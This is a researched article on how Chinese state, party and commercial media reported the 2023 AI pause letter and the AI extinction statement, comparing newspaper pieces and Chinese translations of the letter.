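# Chinese domestic coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

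## The two documents and the kinds of Chinese media that reported them

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two American non-profits published short public warnings about artificial intelligence. In March, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the world's best-known computer scientists signed one or both, as did a handful of Chinese scientists.

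Readers in China learned of the two warnings from news outlets that the Communist Party supervises and, in most cases, owns. Determining how much those readers heard, and whether editors acted before or after the country's leaders spoke about AI risk, requires fairly close attention to wording, dates and ownership.

### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asks all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and cover every key actor. If the labs do not agree quickly, it says, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. It also asks policymakers for new AI regulators, tracking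 of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The signatories did not ask for a halt to all AI development. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. It said that only a very small group of developers had the capability in question, and it named only OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all American or British labs. It also addressed the concern that a pause would let "other countries" catch up, answering that six months was too short for that. The answer does not mention China, but a Chinese editor would probably have understood that China was meant.

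Some of the letter's language would probably have made a translator in China hesitate. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", and Chinese writers on AI also use the phrase loss of control (失控). The signatories also warned of political disruption, "especially to democracy". The institute's page offers the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but not in Chinese, so individual editors or bloggers presumably produced the Chinese versions.

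Staff at the institute wrote the text after consulting outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. On 29 March, when the story broke widely, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk of Tesla and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the number at over 30,000. The letter's page now shows 31,810.

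That jump looks odd, and the early lists were unreliable because somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended and pranksters added people who had never signed. The larger figure may include names that the institute had not yet checked. The signature count is also an unreliable way to date a Chinese report. "More than 1,000" belongs to the first day or two, but Goudarzi (2023) still used it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* at the end of May.

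### What the extinction statement left out

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, treaty or regulator, or blame any company or country. The centre explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion and show how many of them shared that concern.

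Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, went a little further in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He called for guardrails, new institutions and "global action", and cited international cooperation on nuclear weapons as a precedent, but proposed no particular law. The release gave most prominence to Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It mentioned "AI professors from Chinese universities" without naming them. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the problem with false names.

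Roose's (2023) *New York Times* article, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the statement had more than 350 signatories on the day of its release. The centre's page lists names but gives no total, so it provides no later figure to compare with the letter's 31,810.

The two documents were different stories for Chinese newsrooms. An editor could print the extinction statement in full and attach almost any policy to it. The pause letter contained a concrete demand, and it appeared while Chinese companies were racing to build chatbots. According to the American watchdog Freedom House, Chinese regulators had told technology firms in February 2023 to cut off access to ChatGPT and to report their own plans for similar products. Chinese readers could not officially use ChatGPT, the best-known example of the technology that the letter proposed to pause.

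### Who owns the outlets

Scholars of Chinese media usually distinguish outlets owned by the party or government from privately funded ones. Wang and Shi (2022), in *Intermedia Agenda Setting amid the Pandemic*, call these "official" and "semi-privatized commercial" media, and divide the official group by level and speciality. A reader who followed AI news in 2023 would have come across five kinds of outlet.

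| Kind of outlet | Owner | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Central state media | The party's central leadership or the central government | Xinhua, People's Daily |
| Ministry and specialist newspapers | A ministry or national party organisation | Science and Technology Daily, China Youth Daily |
| Party-owned regional newspapers and sites | A provincial or city party committee, often through a media group | Wenhui Daily and The Paper, both in Shanghai |
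| Business and technology sites | Mostly private investors | Sina, Sohu, Caixin |
| Accounts on WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app | Companies and individuals, on a platform that the firm Tencent owns | AI Era (新智元), Synced (机器之心) |

The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Ministries and newspapers also run WeChat accounts, so who owns an account matters more than the platform it is on. Regional papers compete for readers and advertising and can look entirely commercial, but Wang and Shi count them as official because the party owns them and controls their political line.

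*Understanding the audience in framing research*, a study of Chinese reporting on HIV, describes People's Daily as the party's mouthpiece and the paper that sets the tone for others. *Conditional transparency*, a study of early COVID-19 coverage, says that central media institutions exert control over local ones, but that each local outlet also answers to its local government's propaganda department. These two authorities sometimes want different things, which gives local outlets some leeway. An article in Wenhui Daily is therefore good evidence of what Shanghai's propaganda officials would tolerate, but weaker evidence of what Beijing wanted.

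Wang and Shi analysed 350,059 posts about COVID-19 by 3,883 news accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and found that official and commercial media influenced each other's choice of topics. COVID-19 was a national emergency and drew far heavier supervision than a foreign open letter would, so the two kinds of media probably influenced each other at least as freely on AI news.

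### Licences and instructions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, set the basic rules for online news in 2017. The *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), translated by DigiChina, require a licence for anyone who offers news to the public online, including people who run public accounts on messaging apps. Only news organisations and bodies controlled by a news or propaganda department can get a licence for original reporting. Private capital may not enter newsgathering. Commercial sites with a lesser licence may reprint news, but only from central outlets, provincial outlets and others the state approves.

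The rules define news as reporting and comment on politics, economics, military matters, foreign affairs and other public affairs, plus sudden incidents. Science and technology are not on the list, so a WeChat account that translates a letter about machine learning can argue that it isn't publishing news. But Freedom House calls the definition unclear, and the CAC decides after the fact what counts as news. The fine for publishing news without a licence is 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 4,200 US dollars in 2023). Losing the account is a greater threat, and Freedom House reports that the authorities have shut down tens of thousands of independent accounts.

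The CAC also keeps a list of approved news sources. The version in force in 2023 contained 1,358 outlets, according to the China Media Project (2025), a research group that monitors Chinese journalism. Websites may not republish news from any other source, including WeChat accounts and foreign media. The CAC removed Caixin, a business outlet known for investigative reporting, from the list in 2021. Under these rules, a Chinese portal that wanted the pause letter on its front page in March 2023 could not republish a Reuters story. It had to wait for an approved outlet to cover the letter or risk writing its own report.

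Practice was looser than the rules. Wang and Shi say that the authorities never fully enforced the 2017 rules. Observers told Zheng of the *South China Morning Post* that the 2021 list would do little harm to the publishers it dropped. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) found that mainstream sites regularly carry articles from AI Era and Synced, two WeChat accounts with millions of followers each. Strict enforcement of the list would make that difficult, unless the CAC does not treat AI coverage as news.

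Licences determine who may publish. The party's Central Propaganda Department and its local offices regularly tell news sites and platforms what to restrict, and officials tell outlets to amplify state media. The China Project's *Here are all the words Chinese state media has banned* (2017) explains that newspapers can use Xinhua's articles free of charge and that the authorities sometimes order them to.

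*The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that happens. The study looked for clusters of near-identical articles that ten or more of 46 newspapers ran on the same day, and checked the pattern against leaked propaganda orders. On 90 per cent of days from 2012 to 2022, the vast majority of party newspapers carried at least some scripted material. The scripted share varies by subject. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of the study by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, puts it at 40.6 per cent for diplomacy, 18.6 per cent for international affairs and 0.8 per cent for business.

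A warning about AI from American scientists could fall under international affairs or business. The low business figure is probably more accurate for a story about software companies, though that is a guess. Comparing newspapers' coverage is one way to check. If many newspapers ran the same text about the letter on the same day, an order is the likely explanation. If their articles differ in wording, emphasis and date, editors were probably choosing for themselves, within limits they knew well. Those limits include self-censorship, which Freedom House describes as common among journalists and which leaves no directive that could be leaked.

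### Why editors watch readouts

Editors also take guidance from texts that contain no orders to the press. Top party bodies meet in private, and afterwards Xinhua issues an official summary, which foreign analysts call a readout. The readout is often the fullest public account of the meeting. According to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, that was true even of a 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the party's leading body of about two dozen officials.

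People read these summaries very closely. Caixin Global's *Reading the Tea Leaves of Economic Policy* (2018) describes analysts searching a Politburo readout for slight changes in wording that might signal a change in policy. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, advises readers to pay attention to verbs, modifiers and omissions.

RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* explains that party leaders issue set formulations, known as *tifa*, and that officials repeat them word for word to show loyalty. Party media repeat them too. Paraphrasing is risky because a changed word can look like a changed position. An editor can therefore use a phrase about AI risk in a meeting readout both to infer the leaders' priorities and to find safe wording. The readouts that mentioned AI in the spring of 2023 include those from a Politburo meeting on 28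 April and a meeting of the party's Central National Security Commission on 30 May. The pause letter reached Chinese newsrooms before either was issued.

### What counts as evidence

Much of the easily available Chinese coverage is in English and is easy to mistake for domestic coverage. China Daily publishes its English newspaper mainly for foreigners. Global Times, which belongs to People's Daily, has an English edition for readers abroad and a separate Chinese one for readers at home. An English article in either shows that the authorities permitted a state outlet to print it, but not that anyone in China read it or that a Chinese version existed.

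A newspaper's Chinese and English editions may not match, since even official translations can differ from the original. For example, Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, contrasted the phrase "international economic and trade struggles" in the Chinese readout of the Politburo's April 2025 meeting with Xinhua's English text.

Only Chinese-language items can show what domestic readers were told, and where they were published also matters. In 2023 the Chinese-language sites of the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters were behind a block that most people in China never get around, so their articles show what Chinese speakers elsewhere were told.

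The surviving pages are only part of what was published. Platforms sometimes delete articles after publication, even those from respectable magazines. Lingua Sinica (2025) reports that investigative stories by *Sanlian Life Weekly*, on flooding in Beijing and on arrests by police from other regions, vanished from the Chinese internet. An AI letter is far less sensitive than either subject. But pages also disappear for ordinary reasons, such as a redesigned site or an abandoned account, and general search engines cover WeChat articles poorly. A missing page is therefore weak evidence that an article was censored or that none was published. Large state outlets probably keep better archives than small commercial ones, which would make the surviving coverage look more official than the original coverage was.

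Nobody appears to have published a proper count of Chinese media reports on these two documents. The nearest studies cover broader topics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how often the press in different countries mentions broad categories of AI risk. Zhu and Zhong (2024), in *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics*, study AI articles in general on the People's Daily website.

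The closest match is the AI Frontiers analysis by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. It covers 61 mainland Chinese sources on four later Western essays about advanced AI, the earliest from 2024. Technology and financial outlets covered the essays widely, but the only state-affiliated sources to do so were The Paper and one think tank. About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the argument. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial site translated an essay almost in full but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. The author attributes such cuts to individual editors rather than state orders.

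Those figures may not hold for 2023, when Chinese interest in advanced AI was lower and the two documents contained nothing so hostile to Beijing. They are still a reason to compare any Chinese version of the pause letter with the English line by line, because a translation that looks faithful may omit something.

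## What state and party newspapers said about the pause letter

State newspapers covered the pause letter almost at once, but the earliest articles found in searches are all in English. China Daily, which belongs to the party's Central Propaganda Department, reported on the letter on 30 March 2023, a day after the story broke, and published an opinion item supporting it on 3 April. Science and Technology Daily published a sympathetic opinion piece on 13 April. The first known Chinese-language article in a party newspaper is a long feature in Shanghai's Wenhui Daily on 12 May.

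None of these articles contains a full translation of the letter. Each writer summarised it in a few sentences, and the summaries differ quite a lot.

### China Daily on both sides

The first report was a short business story by Liu (2023), *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*. Liu reported that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of a Chinese cybersecurity company, had dismissed the signatories' concerns in a post on Weibo. Liu described the letter only in passing, as a call by Elon Musk and a group of experts and executives for a six-month pause on language models more advanced than GPT-4 because of potential risks to society. Liu did not say what those risks were or what the labs were supposed to do during the pause.

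A longer news report in China Daily (2023) quoted reactions from three technology executives and an economist at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual political and business conference on Hainan island. None of them wanted a pause. One surviving copy of the report is dated 7 April, but the "Thursday" in the text refers to 30 March.

The report's summary of the letter is inaccurate in ways that make the proposal easier to reject. The reporter wrote that the signatories wanted labs to "cease training" models more powerful than GPT-4, but didn't mention the six-month period. The reporter also wrote that companies were resisting a pause in "GPT-4 technology", although the signatories had asked labs to pause only the training of more powerful models. Musk's fellow signatories were described as "dozens of other tech executives", which leaves out the scientists. These errors may not be deliberate,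 since a reporter filing from a busy conference could easily make all three.

On 29 March, the day the letter became news, executives and industry experts at the conference called for companies and the government to develop Chinese large models together and take the lead in global competition, Cheng reported in the next day's China Daily (*China's tech firms, govt require more cooperation*, 2023).

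The paper's opinion page then took the other side. China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), a short unsigned item in English, begins with the letter and two of its signatories, Musk and Stuart Russell. It then goes back to 2017, when more than 2,000 people signed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for keeping AI research beneficial. More than 100 other AI principles and documents have appeared since. The writer doesn't quite say that these have failed, but seems to assume it in calling for a drastic step. Because technology increasingly threatens human survival, the writer argues, it is time to press a "suspension button" for giant AI systems, as the only way to stop high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable.

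The China Daily writer mentions the safety rules to be written during the six-month pause but treats the pause itself as the safeguard. The letter's signatories expected most of the protection to come afterwards, from those rules and from independent audits.

The writer also never says who should impose the pause, and omits the signatories' call for a government moratorium if labs refused. Nor does the writer say whether Chinese labs should stop too, although the newspaper had just quoted Chinese executives saying they would rather not. The item names no Chinese signatory and ignores the letter's critics, even though Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* had reported on 31 March that four AI experts whose work the letter cites had concerns about it.

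On one version of the web page, the call for a suspension button appears under a photograph whose caption says that leading Chinese technology companies do not want a pause. The caption matches the opening sentence of the Boao report word for word, so a web editor most likely reused a stock photograph with its old caption, and probably wasn't trying to add balance or make a joke. The other version has no photograph.

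China Daily printed "BEIJING NEWS" at the end of the second version, probably as a credit to The Beijing News (新京报), a Chinese-language daily controlled by the city's party authorities. The English wording also suggests a Chinese original. The letter calls for "shared safety protocols", which appears in the item as a "security agreement". In Chinese, 安全 means both safety and security, and 协议 can mean either protocol or agreement, so a phrase translated from English into Chinese and back could easily come out that way. Someone working directly from the English letter seems less likely to have made the change.

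If both guesses are right, a newspaper for readers in China called for a pause within about five days of the letter becoming news, much earlier than Wenhui Daily's feature. Searches have not turned up the Chinese original, so this is still an unconfirmed lead.

China Daily, a central newspaper, published a rejection of the letter on Thursday and an endorsement on Monday. Officials would hardly have allowed both if they had settled on a line, so there was probably no fixed line in the first week, at least for foreign readers.

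One prominent warning about AI in state media that month concerned share prices. Fortune (2023) reported that Economic Daily, a state-run newspaper, published a commentary on 10 April about the surge in Chinese technology stocks. The commentator saw signs of a valuation bubble in a sector that had no commercially available products yet, and cautioned against "excessive hype". The commentator's concern was that AI might disappoint investors, which is almost the opposite of the signatories' worry.

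### A ministry newspaper backs the spirit of the letter

On 13 April, Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, published the opinion piece *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023). The piece is in English, so presumably for foreigners, but it makes a fuller case than China Daily's. It puts the number of signatures at more than 15,500 and quotes the letter at some length, including the six-month limit and the line about systems that even their creators cannot understand or reliably control.

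Unlike the China Daily writer, Gong reported some criticism of the letter. Some critics thought it dwelt too much on hypothetical, long-term risks, and The Verge, an American technology site, doubted that it would affect AI research. Gong answered with a list of problems that AI tools were already causing: biased responses, misinformation, loss of privacy and students who cheat. Europol, the EU's police agency, had also warned of phishing and other cybercrime.

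This answer is fairly weak, because the critics complained that the letter concentrated on distant dangers, and a list of present harms tends to support that complaint. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would also do little about students who were already using ChatGPT to cheat.

Gong's next argument is stronger and uses OpenAI's own words against it. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. Gong replies that this point is now, with the last word in capitals. The Future of Life Institute's letter had already quoted the same passage and followed it with almost the same reply. Gong does not attribute the line, the most emphatic in the ministry's newspaper, to the letter, so it reads like the columnist's own.

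Gong concludes that the letter "isn't perfect" but that its spirit is correct. The column quotes two signatories who want to slow down, Simeon Campos of the start-up SaferAI and Gary Marcus of New York University. But Gong closes by asking for more attention to AI regulations and laws "before it's too late", and never explicitly asks China or anyone else to carry out the pause. China Daily's writer had asked for the pause and did not mention laws.

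Gong quotes and names only Western people and organisations, with no Chinese signatory, company or official among them. The strangest omission is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had published draft rules for services like ChatGPT on 11 April. Fortune reported at the time that the draft would make companies go through a security evaluation before offering such services. Two days later, Gong's column in a Chinese ministry's newspaper called for AI regulation without mentioning the draft, though Gong may have filed the piece before the draft came out. Foreign readers would have come away thinking of the AI race as something that happens among American companies.

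The two English opinion pieces refer, in very similar words, to cutting-edge technology that poses potential risks to human survival. Gong may have read the China Daily item, or both writers may have drawn on the same Chinese commentary. The texts otherwise have little in common, and scripted coverage of the kind Waight and colleagues measured would match much more closely.

### Wenhui Daily's feature

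On 12 May 2023, Wenhui Daily, the Shanghai party committee's newspaper, devoted page 7, a technology page, to the risks of generative AI. Shen (2023) wrote both articles on the page: a news feature that fills most of it, and *对话曾毅* ("In conversation with Zeng Yi"), an interview in which Zeng, one of the pause letter's Chinese signatories, explains why he signed.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google at the start of May prompted the feature. The headline is a question about why AI is trickier than earlier new technologies, and the editor wonders in a note whether humans will be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. Shen uses the letter as background, noting that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Yoshua Bengio had signed it, Yann LeCun had openly opposed it and Hinton, then a vice-president at Google,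 had kept quiet. The feature does not mention Musk, whose name comes first in all the English accounts of the letter.

Shen put the number of signatories at just over a thousand, which was out of date. A copy of the letter that the Future of Life Institute produced on 5 May shows 27,565 signatures.

Shen also reports Hinton's remark, at an event on 3 May, that the risk from AI is serious and fairly near but that the idea of stopping its development is naive. This is the closest the feature comes to a verdict on the pause. The rest of the feature says little about whether anyone should stop. It discusses how people have coped with dangerous inventions before, and Shen relies mainly on two experts for this.

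Liang Zheng, deputy head of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the problem as a Collingridge dilemma: regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and once it does, it is often too late or too expensive to act on them. He thinks societies have repeatedly dealt with this dilemma by adjusting as they went along. Cars had brakes before they reached the mass market, and engineers were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. He concedes that AI is moving unusually fast but thinks the response has been reasonably prompt. Italy banned ChatGPT at the end of March, and other European countries were preparing to tighten supervision.

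Shen writes that China is roughly level with the EU on legislation. Liang describes the CAC's draft of 11 April as a bridle on generative AI, because it requires reliable training data and notice to users that content is AI-generated, and imposes liability for harm. He suggests strict controls in high-risk fields and little more than labelling for ordinary office work and entertainment. This domestic material, which Gong's piece lacked, lets Shen present the danger as one that Chinese regulators are already handling.

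Zhang Weiqiang, who heads AI governance research at RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua's AI institute, mostly talks about technical faults. He says that when a language model produces nonsense, it is because of a defect, not because the model has a mind of its own. He worries about fake voices, which the latest tools can copy from three seconds of speech, and about people accepting a chatbot's single answer when a search engine would have given them several. He also thinks that people who always get the right answer immediately will stop making the mistakes that lead to inventions. He proposes using technology to police AI, including software that detects AI-generated content.

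RealAI makes that kind of software. Shen describes the company as one of the world's few "shield" firms and repeats Zhang's statement that its detection system is among the international leaders. Shen is open about what the company does, but doesn't point out that Zhang has a commercial interest in the answer, since RealAI would benefit more from a rule requiring platforms to check their content than from a pause.

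### The letter's four questions in Chinese

Shen paraphrases the letter's four central questions and writes that a careful reader will easily see why the signatories are anxious. According to Shen, they fear that AI will dissolve the meaning of human existence and take apart the relationships that make up human society, not that it is about to surpass human intelligence.

The questions themselves are a fair test of that reading. The right-hand column below is a translation of Shen's Chinese back into English.

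| The letter: should we … | Wenhui Daily: should we … |
|---|---|
| "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" | allow machines to flood information channels and spread lies? |
| "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" | automate all jobs, including those that give people a sense of achievement? |
| "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" | develop non-human intelligence that might eventually surpass or even replace us? |
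| "risk loss of control of our civilization?" | risk civilisation going out of control? |

The Chinese version is mostly faithful, but it omits "propaganda" from the first question. The word would have been awkward to keep because its usual Chinese equivalent, 宣传, is neutral or even positive and is part of the name of the party department that supervises the press. The third question keeps only two of the four verbs. In the fourth, the letter refers to people losing control of their civilisation, while Shen's 文明失控 could also mean that civilisation itself goes out of control. Shen also stops just before the letter's next sentence, which says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

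The first two questions support Shen's interpretation, since they are about truth and work, which matter to people whether or not AI ever outthinks anyone. The third contradicts it. That question is about minds that would outsmart and replace humans, and Shen prints it, including the word "surpass", immediately before saying that the signatories aren't worried about being surpassed. The fourth could support either reading, though most of the letter's readers would probably have connected it with the third.

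A narrower version of the claim holds up better. Shen writes that the signatories do not think AI is *about to* overtake people, and the letter says only that it might "eventually" do so. Some signatories were thinking mainly of nearer problems. In NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), Marcus disagreed with those who expected machines to improve themselves beyond human control in the near term. He was more worried about "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, stressed that these systems could trick people into thinking they were talking to another person. Zhang makes much the same point in Wenhui Daily about the fading line between the artificial and the human.

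But Marcus was explicitly disagreeing with others who were worried, and the letter itself is closer to their view. The note supporting its opening claim lists twelve works, roughly two-thirds of which deal with AI that escapes human control or threatens humanity, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. The rest include papers on jobs and on the social harms of language models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* also emphasised that AI systems were becoming more powerful, with no known upper limit. Its example was a drug-discovery model that researchers had shown could design new biochemical weapons. None of the newspaper articles mentions this danger, which has little to do with the meaning of life.

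Shen's reading misrepresents the letter, although it describes some signatories' views quite well. It also fits the rest of the feature. Just before the passage on the letter, Liang, Zhang and Zeng all argue that current models are not really intelligent. Zeng calls them information processing that merely looks intelligent, and Liang compares intelligence to a sphere of which large models have reached only the surface. If they are right, a letter about machines outsmarting people would be rather silly, but Shen plainly did not want to dismiss one that so many experts had signed. Treating it as a warning about truth and human relationships lets Shen take it seriously without contradicting the other three. It also makes labels, detection software and liability rules look like a sufficient response, although they would not be a sufficient response to the letter's third question.

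Shen did not read the letter as raising the idea that AI might overtake humanity, but censorship is not needed to explain this. Wenhui Daily was evidently free to raise it. The same feature includes Hinton's alarm and reports that OpenAI's chief executive ultimately wants to build AI far beyond human intelligence, and the editor's note about silicon-based successors is more lurid than anything in the letter.

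### The missing Chinese-language reports

Searches by outlet name found no Chinese-language reports on the pause letter published by Xinhua, People's Daily, Guangming Daily, Global Times or Science and Technology Daily between 29 March and mid-May 2023. No search covered CCTV, the state broadcaster, so its coverage is unknown.

These blanks are weak evidence, because the search index contains few Chinese news pages. It would be surprising if Xinhua, which has correspondents worldwide, had published nothing in Chinese about a letter that was on front pages abroad. Nobody can yet say whether the central newspapers ignored the letter, reported it briefly or argued about it. The lack of a known article in People's Daily is not evidence of official disapproval either, particularly since two other central newspapers were praising the letter in English.

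Some coverage also suggests that Chinese readers had already heard of the pause letter. In the interview with Zeng, Shen says the letter had attracted unprecedented attention, which would be an odd thing to tell people who had never heard of it. In Global Times, *AI会灭绝人类* ("Will AI wipe out humanity?"), by Zeng, Chen and Li, discussed the extinction statement after its release on 30 May. The headline includes the question of why the science and technology world has issued a warning *again*, and the editors' introduction calls the statement the second such warning in recent times. The first was almost certainly the pause letter, and the editors did not explain it.

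## Translations, technology media and company replies to the pause letter

Chinese technology sites published the whole pause letter in Chinese within about a day, without waiting for the party press. The translations kept most of the letter's politically awkward phrases but garbled parts of its argument. By the evening of 30 March, several Chinese technology executives had publicly rejected a pause.

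### The first day

*Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), an early report in Time magazine, was online at noon Beijing time on 29 March. The earliest dated Chinese translation of the letter's full text appeared at 10:21 the next morning on Chuangtoutiao (创头条), a site that offers services to start-ups. The translation itself is at least slightly older, because the item, *公开信全文* ("Open letter in full"), is a repost credited to 半导体风向标 ("Semiconductor Weathervane"), evidently an account that follows the chip industry.

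The page links to the Future of Life Institute's website and prints the English under the Chinese, followed by a standard disclaimer that reposting does not imply agreement. A counter below the headline, presumably for page views, shows 13,239. That would be a small audience by Chinese standards, though nobody knows how many people read the translation where it was first published. The rules on online news do not seem to have delayed anyone, probably because they do not clearly cover technology and the translator worked from the institute's own text rather than a foreign news agency's report.

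A summary for information-security professionals probably came out the same morning. Its writer counted 1,344 signatures as of 11 a.m. "today" but gave no date. The count most likely dates from 30 March, because Global Relay's *Musk and global tech experts urge pause in AI development* put the total at over 1,400 within a day of publication, and 11 a.m. on 29 March would have been before Time's report.

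This summary and the Chuangtoutiao translation seem to come from a common source. Both contain a nearly identical sentence about developing powerful AI only when its effects are sure to be good. The English text at the bottom of each page also has the same stray comma where the institute's page has a footnote number. There were probably far fewer separate translations than pages carrying one.

At least two articles about the letter also circulated on WeChat. Copies survive on Redian News, a site that collects posts from the app. It is unclear which accounts wrote the articles, so the copies are evidence of little beyond the wording.

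Such quick translation was common. Bit Wise, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave* (2024) that several Chinese outlets quickly translate any interview with a prominent figure such as Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell.

The outlets best placed to do their own reporting were The Paper, Caixin, Yicai, the technology business sites 36Kr and Huxiu, and the specialist AI accounts Synced, AI Era and QbitAI (量子位). No original article about the letter by any of them from those first days has been found. The three AI accounts probably did not all ignore the biggest AI story of the week. More likely, search engines cover WeChat poorly and missed their articles.

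### Which of the awkward phrases survived

A Chinese editor might have hesitated over four passages in the letter: the mention of "propaganda", the line about "unelected tech leaders", "loss of control of our civilization" and the warning of political disruption, "especially to democracy". Two mainland translations, the Chuangtoutiao text and a bilingual version on CSDN, allow a comparison of all four. CSDN is a blogging site for programmers, and the bilingual version's author dated it 21 April 2023. For contrast, the Taiwanese fact-checking project Cofacts has a translation in traditional characters, *暫停巨型 AI 實驗* ("Pause giant AI experiments"), which a user submitted for checking.

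| Phrase in the letter | Start-up site, 30 March | Programmer's blog, 21 April | Taiwanese copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "propaganda and untruth" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "unelected tech leaders" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "loss of control of our civilization" | Kept, ambiguously | Kept, ambiguously | Kept |
| "especially to democracy" | Missing | Breaks off after "especially" | Kept |

Both mainland versions translate "propaganda" as 宣传, and the security summary also kept the word. Small technology sites apparently did not find it awkward. Wenhui Daily left it out of its paraphrase six weeks later.

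The signatories aimed the line about unelected leaders at the heads of American technology companies, whom a Chinese censor would have had little reason to protect. The line might still look like the riskiest of the four, since Chinese voters do not choose their national leaders in contested elections.

The mainland translators rendered "loss of control" less clearly. Both wrote 失去文明控制, which most readers would take to mean losing control of civilisation but could also mean losing the control that civilisation provides. The Taiwanese text adds small words that remove the ambiguity.

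The Chinese translations of the pause letter on Chuangtoutiao and CSDN omit only the reference to democracy, which is still in the English text on the same pages. On Chuangtoutiao, the Chinese sentence ends at "enormous economic and political damage", without the bracketed phrase that should follow. On CSDN, the bracket opens but the sentence stops after "especially", with a full stop and no closing bracket.

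Two such gaps in the same place look more like caution than a slip. The people who posted the texts, or software that filters certain words, may have removed the phrase. Machine translation alone is a less likely cause, because the Taiwanese copy also reads like machine output but includes the phrase.

One of the WeChat articles on Redian News, *马斯克签署千人联名信* ("Musk signs thousand-person joint letter"), kept the reference to democracy but softened it. The letter's "disruptions" became 变革, a word for transformation that often sounds positive, and the harm to democracy became an "impact on democratic systems". The word "democracy" is not forbidden in China, and the party lists it among its official core values. An order to remove it from the letter would probably have applied to the WeChat article too, so individual caution is the better guess for why it was left out elsewhere.

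### What the mistakes did to the argument

The translation on Chuangtoutiao gets the word "intelligence" wrong in the letter's opening claim, that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The English word covers both the ability to think and the information spies collect, but Chinese has separate words for these, 智能 and 情报, and the translator used the second. Because 竞争情报 is also an established business term for information a company gathers about its rivals, the sentence reads as a warning about AI systems equipped with something like human competitor research.

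That mistake distorts the letter's premise. The signatories were worried because AI was starting to match people at general tasks, so they went on to ask about jobs and about minds that might replace humans. A reader who took the Chinese sentence literally would think the danger lay in the information these systems held. The next paragraph of the Chinese text correctly describes AI as becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, so an attentive reader could have worked out what the first sentence meant.

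The same opening sentence has a second fault. In the English, top AI labs acknowledge the risks. The Chinese uses 认可, which can mean "acknowledge" or "approve", and the grammar allows the word to apply to the AI systems, so the labs may appear to endorse the systems the letter warns about.

A later sentence is almost reversed in translation. The signatories wanted "a stepping back from the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". In Chuangtoutiao's version, labs should take a step back from the dangerous race *in order to advance towards* larger, unpredictable black-box models. The error is partly due to the English wording, because a translator or translation software can easily attach the "to" in "race to" to the wrong word. Cofacts' copy has a similar error, in which labs retreat from the race and end up at the black-box models.

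Some translations also misread "obsolete", which the letter uses as a verb to say that non-human minds might make us obsolete. In the Chuangtoutiao version, those minds might outnumber us, be cleverer than us, *be eliminated*, and even replace us. In the CSDN and Taiwanese versions, the minds go out of date before they replace humanity. The passage is not politically sensitive, so poor translation software is a more likely cause than censorship.

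Some errors are only comic or technical. Both mainland versions translate the "training" of AI systems as 培训, a word normally used for training staff. The signatories also asked for AI that is "aligned", meaning its goals fit human intentions. Chuangtoutiao translates this as 一致, "consistent", which is a much weaker request.

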